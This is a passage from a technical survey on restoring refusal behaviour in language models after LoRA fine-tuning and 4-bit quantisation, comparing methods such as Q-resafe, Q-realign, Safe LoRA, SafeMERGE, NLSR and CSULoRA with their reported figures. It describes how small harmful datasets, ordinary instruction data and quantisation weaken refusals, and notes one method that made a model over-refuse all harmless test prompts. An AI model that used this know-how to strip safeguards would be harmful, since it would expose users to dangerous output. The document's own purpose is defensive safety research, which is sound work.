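The first two rows have the strongest evidence for models between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The choice between HARC and circuit breakers depends mainly on one comparison, in which HARC was slightly safer on Llama and far safer on Qwen.

### What a retention set must contain

A retention set tells the training program which behaviour to leave alone, so anything missing from it has less protection. It should include:

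- **The model's special skill.** Li and colleagues used long reasoning problems for reasoning models and medical questions for the medical model.
- **Ordinary conversation.** UltraChat served this purpose in both circuit breakers and HARC.
- **Harmless requests that sound dangerous.** Without these, the adapter can learn to refuse alarming words. RepBend, another representation method that Chua and colleagues tested, cut Qwen's attack score to 1.9 but made it refuse every harmless XSTest prompt.
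- **Harmful requests that the model already refuses, with its refusals.** When Zou and colleagues left these out, the model resisted attacks better but lost ability.
- **Harmless requests in the format of the attacks.** If every role-play or coding prompt in the training data is harmful, the format itself becomes a reason to refuse. This follows from how training works, and none of these studies tested it separately.

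The answers should come from the model before repair wherever possible. Penalising changes in activations or predictions does this automatically, because the frozen model supplies the target. An activation penalty protects only the computation up to the highest layer where it is applied, so a penalty on the output predictions is safer if there are adapters above that layer.

About 1,000 examples were enough to preserve maths ability in SafeReAct, while HARC filled half of every batch with harmless examples. Prompts in the retention set can't also be used to measure over-refusal. Zou and colleagues trained on XSTest, so they measured over-refusal on real user requests from the WildChat dataset.

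## Repairing a 4-bit model with QLoRA

QLoRA trains an adapter on a frozen model stored at about 4 bits per weight. Rounding the weights can change how often the model refuses, training the adapter can change it again, and converting the repaired model to another format can undo the repair. Published figures often combine these effects, so readers can't tell which one caused a high rate of harmful responses after QLoRA training.

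### The effect of 4-bit storage alone

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. One test used 562 harmful requests, forced each answer to start with the first eight tokens of a compliant one, and measured how often the model continued to comply. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak without forcing the opening. A language model judged whether each answer did what the request asked.

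Almost any change to the weights alters some answers. Even 8-bit copies changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of the forced-start prompts, but the changes largely cancelled out, so no model's overall compliance rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. Kaya therefore compared rates instead of counting changed answers. The table gives the percentage-point change in that rate from 16 bits to 4 bits, with 95% intervals unless marked.

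| Model | Forced start | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 (+2.8 to +9.8) | −2.3 (−6.5 to +2.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 (90%: −3.0 to +3.0) | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 (90%: −3.6 to +0.4) | +3.8 (+0.2 to +7.5) |

The Qwen3 result on jailbreaks was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The Qwen2.5 result may be an underestimate, since Kaya's own labels gave a rise of 19.4 points, though with a wide interval (6.0 to 33.4). Llama became stricter but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points.

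Kaya then tested whether any change of the same size would have had these effects. If W is the original matrix and Ŵ its 4-bit version converted back to 16 bits, the rounding error is E = Ŵ − W. Kaya built six random variants of each affected model, three with the entries of E shuffled within small groups and three with Gaussian noise of the same size. These variants shifted Qwen2.5 by +0.4 points on average (−2.1 to +2.8) and Llama by −1.1 (−4.0 to +1.8), so size alone doesn't explain the shifts. Subtracting E instead of adding it gave estimates in the opposite direction, −3.0 for Qwen2.5 and +3.7 for Llama, while doubling E gave +10.7 and −17.8.

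Single random variants of Llama varied widely around the average, from −7.3 to +6.5 points. A change of this size can evidently move refusals either way, depending on its exact pattern, which differs between 4-bit formats. Q4_K_M, from llama.cpp, shifted neither model significantly. AWQ, which uses sample text to protect the weights that matter most, shifted Qwen2.5 by +4.8 points but had no clear effect on Llama. Kaya didn't test bitsandbytes, the library that QLoRA normally uses, so the results give no reason to expect a QLoRA base model to be safer or less safe than the original.

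The usual quality check would also miss the problem. Adding only half of E to Llama barely changed the probabilities it gave to ordinary text, but lowered its rate of complying with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

Larger models have shown bigger safety losses. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with AWQ under six settings for how randomly the model picks its next token. At 4 bits, the harmful rate rose by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points on Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 on Gemma. The 8-bit versions got worse by nearly as much, which seems to conflict with Kaya's stable 8-bit rates. The two studies used different models and quantisers, and *Q-resafe* gives no intervals. It also reports a harmful rate of 23.9% for NF4, the format QLoRA uses, but gives no 16-bit figure under the same conditions.

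### Quantising with a safety loss

Many quantisers choose their settings to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this objective is incomplete, because a small average error can still undo what safety training changed. Their loss is

L = KL(p_aligned ‖ p_4bit) − α KL(p_base ‖ p_4bit)

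KL measures how far the second set of token probabilities is from the first. Lowering the loss moves the 4-bit model towards the aligned chat model and away from the base model, which has had no safety training. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the aligned model gives the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 on which the aligned and base models differ most. The program adjusts scalings and rotations of the matrices before rounding them, using 128 samples of ordinary text and no safety data. This took 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B on one A100, compared with 22 minutes for the same quantiser without the new loss.

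On Llama 3.1 8B, the score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, was 62.6% at 16 bits, 57.5% after ordinary quantisation and 60.1% with the new loss. MMLU scores were 68.3%, 62.8% and 62.7%. Ordinary quantisation lowered both scores by similar amounts, which weakens the claim that safety is especially fragile. The new loss reversed about half of the drop in SafetyBench and lowered MMLU by only 0.1 points. The SafetyBench gains were much smaller on Llama 2 7B (48.9% to 49.7%) and Qwen2-7B (66.5% to 66.8%). They also depended on α, with values from 0.1 to 0.5 giving Llama 3.1 scores between 58.1% and 58.7%.

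The simplest version of the loss, with α = 1 and every token included, has no minimum, although Wee and colleagues argue that its minimum is an exact match with the aligned model. If the base model gives some token a higher probability than the aligned model does, the 4-bit model can lower the loss without limit by pushing that token's probability towards zero. This probably explains why perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 8 to 69,031 in that version. Limiting the second term to 500 tokens kept it at 8.43.

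These results are only indirect evidence about QLoRA. The method rounds activations to 4 bits as well as weights, which is much harsher than rounding weights alone, and SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe option, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Still, the choice of quantiser can matter to a repair before any adapter training starts.

### Training an adapter on a 4-bit model

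Chen and colleagues also measured safety after QLoRA training on three kinds of data, which they call risk levels. Risk-I is ordinary conversation from UltraChat. Risk-II is ten examples that teach the model to obey every instruction but contain nothing openly harmful. Risk-III is harmful instructions with harmful answers, taken from AdvBench.

Each figure below is the percentage of harmful AdvBench instructions that the model followed. The system prompt told the model to always execute the user's instructions. For Risk-II, it instead told the model to be absolutely obedient, which made the test harder. Risk-II also used different training data.

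| Model and training data | 16-bit model | QLoRA, 8-bit | QLoRA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no training | 0.3 | – | – |
| Risk-I | – | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Risk-II | 68.2 | 76.7 | 83.4 |
| Risk-III, 10 examples | 50.0 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| Risk-III, 100 examples | 80.3 | 92.1 | 95.7 |
| Gemma 7B, no training | 9.2 | – | – |
| Risk-I | – | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| Risk-II | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| Risk-III, 10 examples | 42.3 | 58.9 | 61.3 |
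| Risk-III, 100 examples | 70.0 | 70.6 | 70.9 |

Most of the safety damage in this table seems to come from the training data, although Chen and colleagues conclude that QLoRA damages safety more than the other quantisation methods they tried. Harmful examples ruined the 16-bit models too, and going from 8 bits to 4 added at most 6.7 points. The large gap between 16-bit training and QLoRA on ten harmful examples could come from the adapter or its learning rate, because Chen and colleagues don't say how they trained the 16-bit models.

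The most worrying result, 42.3% after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, has no 16-bit comparison. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakens refusals even without quantisation, so 4-bit storage may have little to do with this result. The amount of data is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues describe the set as ten conversations in one place and as one pass through a much larger UltraChat dataset in another.

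None of these runs included refusals in the training data. They are a reason not to assume that a model is still safe after QLoRA fine-tuning for another purpose, but they don't show that a QLoRA repair would fail.

### How Q-resafe repairs the damage

Q-resafe assumes that the 16-bit original, or some other well-aligned model, is still available and safe. The repair has four steps:

1. Both models answer the same prompts. The original's answer becomes the preferred one and the 4-bit model's answer the rejected one, so nobody has to write or label anything.

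2. The program scores every weight by |W × ∂L/∂W|, where L is the negative log-probability of an answer, and averages over a calibration set. The score estimates how much the loss would change if that weight became zero. The top 60% count as safety-critical, and the program repeats the selection every 1,000 steps.

3. DPO trains the two LoRA matrices, with the unrepaired 4-bit model as the reference. Masks hold some entries of those matrices at their current values.

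4. The program rounds the product of the LoRA matrices to the low-precision format and adds it to the 4-bit weights, which themselves stay frozen.

It is less clear which weights of the final model stay unchanged. The stated objective masks the product AB, so an unselected weight should get no update. The algorithm instead masks A and B separately. Each entry of AB depends on a whole row of A and a whole column of B, so freezing some entries of A and B can't generally protect an arbitrary set of individual weights. The rank is also uncertain, since the main text gives 2,048 and the appendix gives 128.

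The repair worked well on Llama 2 7B after Risk-I training, reducing the harmful rate from about 42% to 1.8%. After Risk-II and Risk-III training with ten examples, the repaired models had harmful rates of 13.6% and 13.5%, far below the damaged models but well above the original 0.3%. The NF4 model's rate fell from 23.9% to 5.5%.

Selecting weights contributed little to this. Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights they updated:

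| Weights updated | Harmful rate | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

They take the rise at the bottom of the table as proof that identifying critical weights matters, but that row is the unrepaired model. The safest and most capable model was repaired without selection. Selection did save time. They also report no run with randomly chosen weights, the control that made Yu and colleagues' row selection convincing.

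The training objective made a much larger difference. On models damaged by QLoRA, supervised training left a harmful rate of 26.9%, while plain DPO and Q-resafe both reached 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues, who included QLoRA among their repair methods, had less success with DPO on models damaged this way. Chen and colleagues' DPO may have done better because its preferred answers came from the model's own safe version.

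### Choosing layers on a 4-bit model

Q-resafe selects individual weights throughout the model. Chen and colleagues don't report how those weights are distributed across layers, so their results give no reason to prefer early, middle or late layers. An engineer could add up Q-resafe's weight scores within each layer to identify candidate layers. But computing the scores requires gradients for the frozen weights, which QLoRA normally avoids computing, and large gradients have been a poor predictor of where training works best.

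A non-exhaustive search of research from 2025 onwards found no study of QLoRA safety repair confined to chosen layers, though one may exist. The two closest studies each cover part of the problem. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* compares layers for safety training but uses LoRA without 4-bit storage. Islam tested upper-layer adapters on a 4-bit model but measured commonsense, not refusals.

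Rounding errors occur in every layer, and an adapter in the middle third can only compensate for the effects of errors in earlier layers, not correct them. Until someone tests whether this matters for refusals, adapters on all layers are the safer default for a 4-bit model, with a restricted placement as an extra run for comparison.

### Why a merged repair can disappear

A model repaired with QLoRA computes with Ŵ + sBA, where Ŵ is the dequantized 4-bit weight matrix, BA is the adapter's low-rank update, and s is its scaling factor. Adding the update to Ŵ in 16 bits keeps the repair nearly intact but makes the file as large as the original 16-bit model. Rounding the sum back to 4 bits makes the file small again but can damage the repair.

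Every entry of Ŵ is already one of the 16 values available in its block. In a block whose largest absolute value is 0.08, the NF4 values around 0.02 are 0.0129, 0.0197 and 0.0270. When the merged weights are rounded to 4 bits again, an entry stored as 0.0197 returns to 0.0197 unless the adapter lowers it by more than 0.0034 or raises it by more than 0.0037. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports that nearly all the updates it measured were too small to change the stored value, so rounding after the merge erases them.

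The exceptions are blocks where the update changes the shared scale. In one of *Scale-QLoRA*'s tests, this minority of blocks kept 83.3% of the gain from fine-tuning, while the others kept 0.6%. In NF4, changing a block's largest weight also rescales the other 63 weights, regardless of how the adapter was meant to change them.

More careful rounding can give worse results. On gpt-oss-120B, a model much larger than those in most repair studies, choosing the scales to minimise squared error lowered scores on two text classification tasks by 16.8 and 17.3 percentage points, while simple rounding lowered them by 2.6 and 0.8. The 4-bit weights closest to the merged weights are usually the ones from before the repair, and a better search is more likely to find them.

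These are classification results, so the loss for a safety repair may be larger or smaller. Losing the repair would be easy to miss because the model would keep its ordinary abilities. Wee and colleagues cite a similar case, in which quantisation restored up to 83% of the information that models had been trained to forget.

Merging the adapter into the original 16-bit W avoids part of the problem. Entries of W lie anywhere between the 4-bit values, so even a small update changes how some of them round. On average, rounding preserves the update but adds noise. However, the adapter was trained with Ŵ, and the merged model lacks the rounding error that was present during training. Kaya's results suggest that this difference alone could change the model's refusals.

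Some methods are designed with the merge in mind. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) classifies them by where the rounding happens. QLoRA rounds the base model but not the adapter. LoftQ does the same but chooses the 4-bit weights and the adapter's starting values together, so that their sum is close to W. Merge-aware training rounds the sum W + sBA at every step and ignores the rounding when calculating gradients, so it trains the merged model directly.

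*QA-LoRA* (2023) makes an exact merge possible by restricting the adapter. In its format, a weight is α(q − β), where q is the stored integer and a group of weights shares the scale α and the zero point β. The adapter receives only the sum of the inputs in each group, so for a given output it adds the same amount sp to every weight in the group:

α(q − β) + sp = α(q − (β − sp/α))

Merging the adapter changes only the zero point β, so no integer needs rounding again, but the adapter can't adjust weights within a group separately. This doesn't work on a standard QLoRA model because NF4 has no zero point.

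### Restoring safety during quantisation

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids the merge by repairing the model as part of quantisation. It is meant for a model that was safe until fine-tuning removed its refusals, and that is due to be compressed anyway. It needs harmful prompts but no safe answers to them.

They start with the version from before fine-tuning and train a simple linear classifier on each layer's activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts. It takes the form w·h + b, where h is the layer's activation averaged over all tokens. Then they quantise the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, using 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, the loss keeps the layer's output close to what it was. On harmful ones, it is

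λ log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

where ĥ is the quantised activation and λ sets the strength. This pushes the activation further onto the harmful side of the boundary, where the safe model would have refused. The only trainable numbers are the quantiser's own settings, which rescale channels and clip extreme weights.

Most of the results are for 8-bit weights and activations. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on instruction data with between 0% and 20% harmful examples. Q-realign cut the average harmful rate from 37.3% to 7.6%, while MMLU fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. With 10% harmful data, the rate fell from 67.1% to 4.0% on Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

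Llama's results were weaker with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the setting closest to QLoRA, than at 8 bits. The harmful rate was 13.6%, compared with 8.7% at 8 bits, and MMLU was 45.4%, compared with 47.8%. When activations were also 4-bit, the harmful rate fell to 2.9%, but only because the model had become incoherent.

Q-realign optimises one layer at a time, so it needs only 7.0 GB of memory for a 7B model and 8.1 GB for a 9B model, which is in the same range as QLoRA. Repairing the 7B model took 1.4 GPU-hours on an A6000 or about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer card. Tan and colleagues measured responses to plain harmful requests and task accuracy, but not jailbreaks or over-refusal. Over-refusal could well increase, because the method pushes activations towards "harmful". They trained the later half of the layers for three times as many epochs as the earlier half, but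 didn't test whether this helped.

### Order of operations

An engineer who can repair the model at 16 bits should generally do so and quantise afterwards.

1. Test the 16-bit model and the exact 4-bit build on the same harmful and harmless prompts, and count the changes in each direction. In Kaya's jailbreak test, 54 of 400 prompts worked on Llama only at 16 bits and 13 only at 4 bits, a net change of −10.3 points. If only the 4-bit build is unsafe, try 8 bits or another 4-bit format before training anything.

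2. If the 16-bit model is unsafe and fits in memory, train a LoRA adapter on it and test the result. Merge the adapter into the 16-bit weights, quantise the merged model and repeat the test, because the rounding error is new. Q-realign is an alternative if a safe earlier version exists and 8 bits is acceptable.

3. If the 16-bit model doesn't fit, train with QLoRA on the 4-bit build that users will get, and keep the adapter separate. Run the safety and over-refusal tests in the serving software, with the adapter on and off. A server that converts the base model to a different 4-bit format has changed the model under the adapter.

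4. If the server can't run a separate adapter, convert the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits, merge there and test. Return to 4 bits only with a method designed for merging, and then calculate how much of the repair is left:

share kept = (h_before − h_merged) / (h_before − h_adapter)

Here h is the rate of harmful responses, measured on the same prompts before the repair, after merging the adapter, and with the adapter kept separate. If the three rates are 40%, 30% and 8%, the merged model retains 10 of the 32 percentage points of improvement, or 31%, so it is better to deploy the adapter separately.

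## Correcting an adapter that has damaged safety

A task adapter can teach a model a useful skill, such as summarising conversations, while weakening its refusals. Switching the adapter off brings the refusals back but loses the skill. If the owner still has the training data, the simplest remedy is to add safety examples and train again. People who downloaded the adapter rarely have that data, so several methods change the weights of the finished adapter instead.

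### Damage from harmless training data

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, measured how much safety a model can lose without any harmful training data. They trained adapters for four chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, using both LoRA and SaLoRA, their own version of LoRA. They then used Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' answers to harmful requests from AdvBench. The table gives the harmful rate in per cent, at rank 16 and then at rank 32.

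| Model | Before training | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 23.7 / 31.7 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 15.7 / 13.8 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 11.7 / 8.7 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5 / 71.7 | 31.7 / 36.5 |

LoRA made every model less safe, and doubling the rank made things worse only for Llama 2 7B.

To look for the cause, they trained a linear classifier on each layer of the original Llama 2 7B to separate harmful requests with safe answers from harmless ones. When they applied the same classifiers to the fine-tuned model, accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. They conclude that the adapter had changed the features that trigger refusal. But a classifier fitted to the old activations will also fail if the features have merely moved. Training a new classifier on the fine-tuned model would show whether the information is still there,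 and Guo and colleagues' results suggest it would be.

SaLoRA tries to keep those features in place. For each adapted matrix W, the program runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and collects the matrix's outputs. Singular value decomposition then gives the 32 strongest output directions, which form the columns of U. The fixed safety module is

C = I − UUᵀ

and the adapter contributes CBAx instead of BAx. Multiplying by C removes whatever the adapter would have added along those 32 directions. A matrix with 4,096 outputs still leaves the adapter 4,064 directions to use. After training, the program multiplies C into B, so the adapter keeps its usual shape.

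The fixed module makes training harder. To compensate, SaLoRA initialises A and B from strong directions of W that matter for the task and subtracts their initial product from the frozen weights, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at the start. Without this initialisation, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA on commonsense questions. With it, Llama 2 7B averaged 62.9% on eight commonsense tests at rank 16, compared with 59.2% for LoRA, and its harmful rate was 0.0%, compared with 7.8% for LoRA. The preparation took about seven minutes, and training took three hours.

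The 300 prompts also came from AdvBench, so the safety tests used requests much like those used to build the module. Like freezing the safety layers, SaLoRA also has to be in place when task training begins. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) applied SaLoRA as a filter to finished adapters, and the harmful rate was 54.1% before and 54.5% after.

### Projecting the update onto alignment directions

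Safe LoRA is designed for finished adapters. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the weights of the chat model and of the base model from which its developer made it. For each adapted matrix, they calculate

V = W_aligned − W_base

V contains everything that chat training changed, including conversational style and instruction-following as well as safety. They then project the adapter's update ΔW onto the output directions of V. The standard projection matrix is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but they mostly use a version that takes 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2:

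C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The last step compares the update with its projection:

similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise ΔW is unchanged.

As a 2 by 2 example, let V = [1 0; 0 0] and ΔW = [1 0; 2 0], where semicolons separate rows. The norm of V is 1, so C = [1 0; 0 0] and the projected update is CΔW = [1 0; 0 0]. The similarity is 1/(√5 × 1) = 0.447. A threshold of 0.5 therefore triggers the replacement, and the adapter loses the 2 in its second row. A threshold of 0.4 would leave the adapter unchanged.

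SaLoRA makes almost the opposite assumption to Safe LoRA, keeping the adapter away from directions linked to safety rather than confining it to them. If SaLoRA's protected output direction were the first row, it would delete the 1 and keep the 2. The two methods may not use the same directions, however, because SaLoRA finds them from activations and Safe LoRA finds them from weights.

Another problem with the formulas is that if V is square and invertible, the standard projection matrix is exactly the identity, so projecting changes nothing. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the standard projection restored safety almost as well as the fast version, so either their matrices were not invertible or rounding errors affected the calculation.

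The fast version isn't a true projection, because its output scales with the size of V. If V in the example were ten times smaller, the similarity would still be 0.447, but the replacement would be [0.1 0; 0 0]. For a square matrix, C multiplies the output directions by an average factor equal to the root-mean-square entry of V. Weights in these models are often around 0.02, and chat training usually changes them by less than that. Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by switching the adapter off in the modules it selects.

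One of Hsu and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then projected every module. Projection cut the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from 95.76% to 3.03% and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.54 to 6.34. Deleting the adapter would have had nearly the same effect, since the original model scored 3.03% and 6.31.

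#### Results with a useful task

Mixing 100 harmful examples with 1,000 conversation summaries gave a better test, because the adapter also learned a skill worth keeping. The adapters covered the query and value matrices, a total of 64 modules in each model. Hsu and colleagues call each module a layer. With a threshold of 0.35, they projected seven modules (11%) in Llama-2-7B-Chat. About 35% of the modules in Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection, which they attribute to the model's weaker safety training.

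The summary score below measures word overlap with reference summaries, and the unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase.

| Training or correction | Llama 2: summary score | Llama 2: unsafe rate | Llama 3: summary score | Llama 3: unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.0 | 3.0% | 28.7 | 6.4% |
| Summaries only | 49.6 | 9.7% | 49.0 | 7.3% |
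| Summaries and harmful examples | 50.7 | 45.5% | 49.4 | 20.6% |
| The same, then Safe LoRA | 49.8 | 8.8% | 49.0 | 10.3% |
| The same, with ten safety examples added | 50.2 | 10.3% | 48.9 | 8.5% |

Safe LoRA removed most of the damage and lowered the task score by less than one point. Adding ten safety examples to the training data worked about as well. Ten examples were too few for Alpaca's 50,000 instructions, though. The unsafe rate was still 80% with them, while Safe LoRA reduced it from 86.7% to 6.7%. These Alpaca figures overstate the danger, since GPT-4 rated the uncorrected answers only 2.25 out of 5 for harmfulness on average.

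Other results for Safe LoRA were weaker. On a Gemma model, it cut the unsafe rate from 93.3% to 32.4% but also lowered the summary score from 49.9 to 46.5. In the SaLoRA experiments, it lowered the harmful rate of Llama 2 7B only from 23.7% to 15.7% at rank 16. Damage also seems to vary between runs. Hsu and colleagues report an unsafe rate before correction of 45% in one experiment with roughly 10% harmful data and 18% in another.

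The number of modules to project depends on how much the adapter has damaged safety. It was 18 when harmful examples made up 30% of the training data and 34 when they made up 50%. The calculation needs no data, but the owner still needs harmful prompts and task questions to choose a threshold.

### Putting safer weights back

Safe LoRA can only reshape or shrink what the adapter has learned. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test to find damaged modules, but blend in a separate safety adapter there:

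ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

The safety adapter is trained on between 100 and 2,500 harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and the safest version is kept. In the 2 by 2 example with α = 0.8, the blend keeps 1.6 of the value of 2 that Safe LoRA deletes and adds a fifth of the safety update. Unflagged modules keep the task adapter unchanged.

They compared the two methods on school maths (GSM8K) and medical questions (PubMedQA). Each cell gives task accuracy, then the rate of harmful responses to a set of requests called DirectHarm, both in per cent.

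| Model and task | Original | Task adapter | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, maths | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, medicine | 73.6 / 18.2 | 79.6 / 26.0 | 82.8 / 19.5 | 80.3 / 8.5 |

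SafeMERGE was safer in every case, with similar accuracy. It made Qwen safer than it had been before task training, because the safety adapter added new refusal training. The method requires one more training run, though the owner can probably reuse the same safety adapter for other tasks on that model.

Blending selectively seems to preserve task accuracy. RESTA, an earlier method that adds a fixed safety vector to the whole model, lowered Llama's harmful rate on the medical task to 5.8%, but accuracy fell to 57.1%, barely above the original model's. RESTA and SafeMERGE differ in more than how much of the model they change, so this comparison can't show whether the similarity test picks the right modules. Blending the same safety adapter into an equal number of randomly chosen modules would be a fairer test.

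#### Replacing individual weights

Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR*, select individual entries of the LoRA matrices, which they call neurons. Their method, neuron-level safety realignment, assumes that the developer also used LoRA for the original safety training. If W₀ is the adapter after supervised safety training and W_a the adapter after further preference training, they build a more cautious reference by continuing in the same direction:

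W_e = W_a + β(W_a − W₀)

With the default β of 0.9, the reference extends the weight change from preference training by almost the same amount again. The method passes safe answers to harmful prompts through the reference, finds the strongest output directions and selects the 20% of entries that matter most for them. It then compares these entries with those in the damaged adapter, layer by layer, and picks layers to correct at random, with more weight on those that differ most. In the chosen layers, the reference values replace the selected entries, and the other entries keep their task values.

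Yi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on sentiment classification, with harmful examples making up between 1% and 30% of the training data. The average harmful rate was 61.1% before correction, 53.1% with Safe LoRA and 22.8% with their method, while task accuracy stayed between 94% and 95%. On GSM8K, accuracy was 51.0% before correction, 27.2% with Safe LoRA and 55.6% with their method.

They also replaced randomly selected entries, which Hsu and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues don't do in their main comparisons. Replacing random entries reduced the harmful rate from 56.6% to 46.1%, while replacing the chosen ones reduced it to 20.4%, so the choice of entries mattered. Yu and colleagues found the same when they selected rows for safety training.

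Extrapolating to the cautious reference also helped, lowering the harmful rate from 41.5% to 25.1% in a separate comparison on GSM8K. When the model's original safety training was purely supervised, the whole method lowered the rate only from 53.3% to 46.6%. Because the method needs W₀ and W_a, it suits a company that runs a fine-tuning service and has kept its own safety adapters. Someone who downloads a chat model and a task adapter has neither.

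### Shrinking the update instead of replacing it

Like Safe LoRA, *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) needs only the base and chat weights, but it has no threshold. It finds the main input and output directions of V, keeping enough to account for 95% of V's squared size. It then splits each update into four blocks, depending on whether only the input directions, only the output directions, both or neither are among those kept.

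The block that matches V on both sides stays unchanged. For every other block b, they look for a new value X that stays close to the old value ΔW_b but isn't too large, by minimising

½‖X − ΔW_b‖² + ½λ_b‖X‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives X = ΔW_b/(1 + λ_b). The penalty depends on the block's share of the update:

λ_b = E_b / (E_both + 0.05E_total)

where E is the sum of squared entries. Blocks that are large compared with the matching part shrink the most, but even a block that contains the whole update keeps 1/21 of its size.

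In the 2 by 2 example, the matching block contains the 1 and another block contains the 2. Their energies are 1 and 4, so λ = 4/(1 + 0.25) = 3.2, and the 2 shrinks to 2/4.2 = 0.48. Safe LoRA would delete the 2 or leave it unchanged, depending on the threshold. Finally, CSULoRA finds the closest update of the original rank, so the corrected adapter fits wherever the old one did.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small chat models on 19,000 examples of following precise instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. The task score below is the average on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions. The unsafe rate is the share of AdvBench requests answered without a recognised refusal.

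| Correction | Llama 3.2 3B: task score | Llama 3.2 3B: unsafe rate | Gemma 3 4B: task score | Gemma 3 4B: unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.6 | 2.7% | 76.5 | 2.5% |
| LoRA, uncorrected | 83.0 | 60.6% | 84.4 | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1% | 85.1 | 4.0% |
| SaLoRA, used during training | 81.6 | 40.6% | 85.0 | 54.6% |
| RESTA | 66.5 | 5.2% | 63.6 | 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7% | 85.8 | 1.4% |

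CSULoRA worked on both models, while Safe LoRA worked on one and failed on the other at the same threshold. Even with CSULoRA's softer correction, Llama kept only 60% of the improvement from task training. These results come from one random seed, and counting refusal phrases doesn't show how harmful the other answers were.

CSULoRA was much less effective in Arazzi and colleagues' tests, where it lowered the average harmful rate of adapters on chat models only from 54.1% to 43.6% across eight professional subjects. The two set-ups used different adapters, judges and prompts, and nobody has run them side by side to find out which difference matters.

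### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and CSULoRA all treat the main directions of V as a guide to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested that assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used both V and a second difference matrix, from base models they had trained only on safe answers.

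Ponkshe and colleagues examined one update from training on maths and another from training on harmful answers. Neither lay more along the main safety directions than along random ones. But the part of the maths update that lay along the safety directions improved maths more than an equal part along random directions, and the same part of the harmful update increased harmful behaviour more. They conclude that any training has a strong effect along these directions.

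They then trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, producing updates much like a damaged task adapter. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and average harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update along the top quarter of the alignment directions gave 75% accuracy and a harmfulness of 1.56. Keeping the same number of random directions gave 75% and 1.40, so the alignment directions preserved more of the harm but no more of the maths skill. On the smaller Qwen models, the alignment directions preserved slightly more of both than random directions did.

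Nor did a different set of directions seem to do better. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of two updates, stored in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, with the measure

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

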